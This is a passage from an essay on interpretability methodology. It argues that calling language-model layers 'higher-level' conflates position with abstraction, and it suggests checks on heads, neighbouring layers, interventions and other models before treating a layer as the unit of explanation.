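Many researchers would reply that when they call a layer's features "higher-level", they mean only that the features are later and more abstract, and that their readers understand this. People also call a court higher without meaning that it consists of lower courts, and neuroscientists speak of higher brain areas in the same way.

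This defence works if both parts of the shorthand are true and nothing else depends on the word. To test a sentence, we can replace "higher-level" with "later and more abstract". "The higher-level neurons in Geva and colleagues' model respond more to topics than to exact words" passes, because those neurons are later and the researchers measured how much they depend on exact wording. "This fact is high-level, so we should edit a late layer" fails, because a fact can be abstract without a late layer being the right place to edit it.

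The shorthand also fails when later layers are not more abstract. In the last layers of many language models, features become more tied to particular tokens, so these layers are less abstract in that sense even though they come later. In GPT-J, the instances of a rule peaked later than its formula. In such cases, a writer who calls a layer "higher-level" has to say whether the term refers to position or abstraction.

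Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat their unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis, which is one way to keep the shorthand from turning into an assumption. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, information about a task remains readable from the whole population of neurons even after researchers exclude the individually selective ones. Someone who had studied only those selective neurons would have missed this. But the single neuron isn't always the wrong unit, since changing certain individual units in an artificial network changes its behaviour.

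The same advice can apply to layers. Suppose a researcher finds that layer 18 represents whether a user is joking. Before calling layer 18 the level at which the model understands humour, they could check whether a few of its heads are enough, whether the feature is just as readable in layers 12 and 24, whether changing it affects the model's reply, and whether the result holds in another model. Hu and colleagues note that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. If that happened here, the algorithm would be a better unit of explanation than the layer. Hu and colleagues argue from earlier research and report no new experiments, so nobody has yet shown how many mistakes the procedure would prevent.
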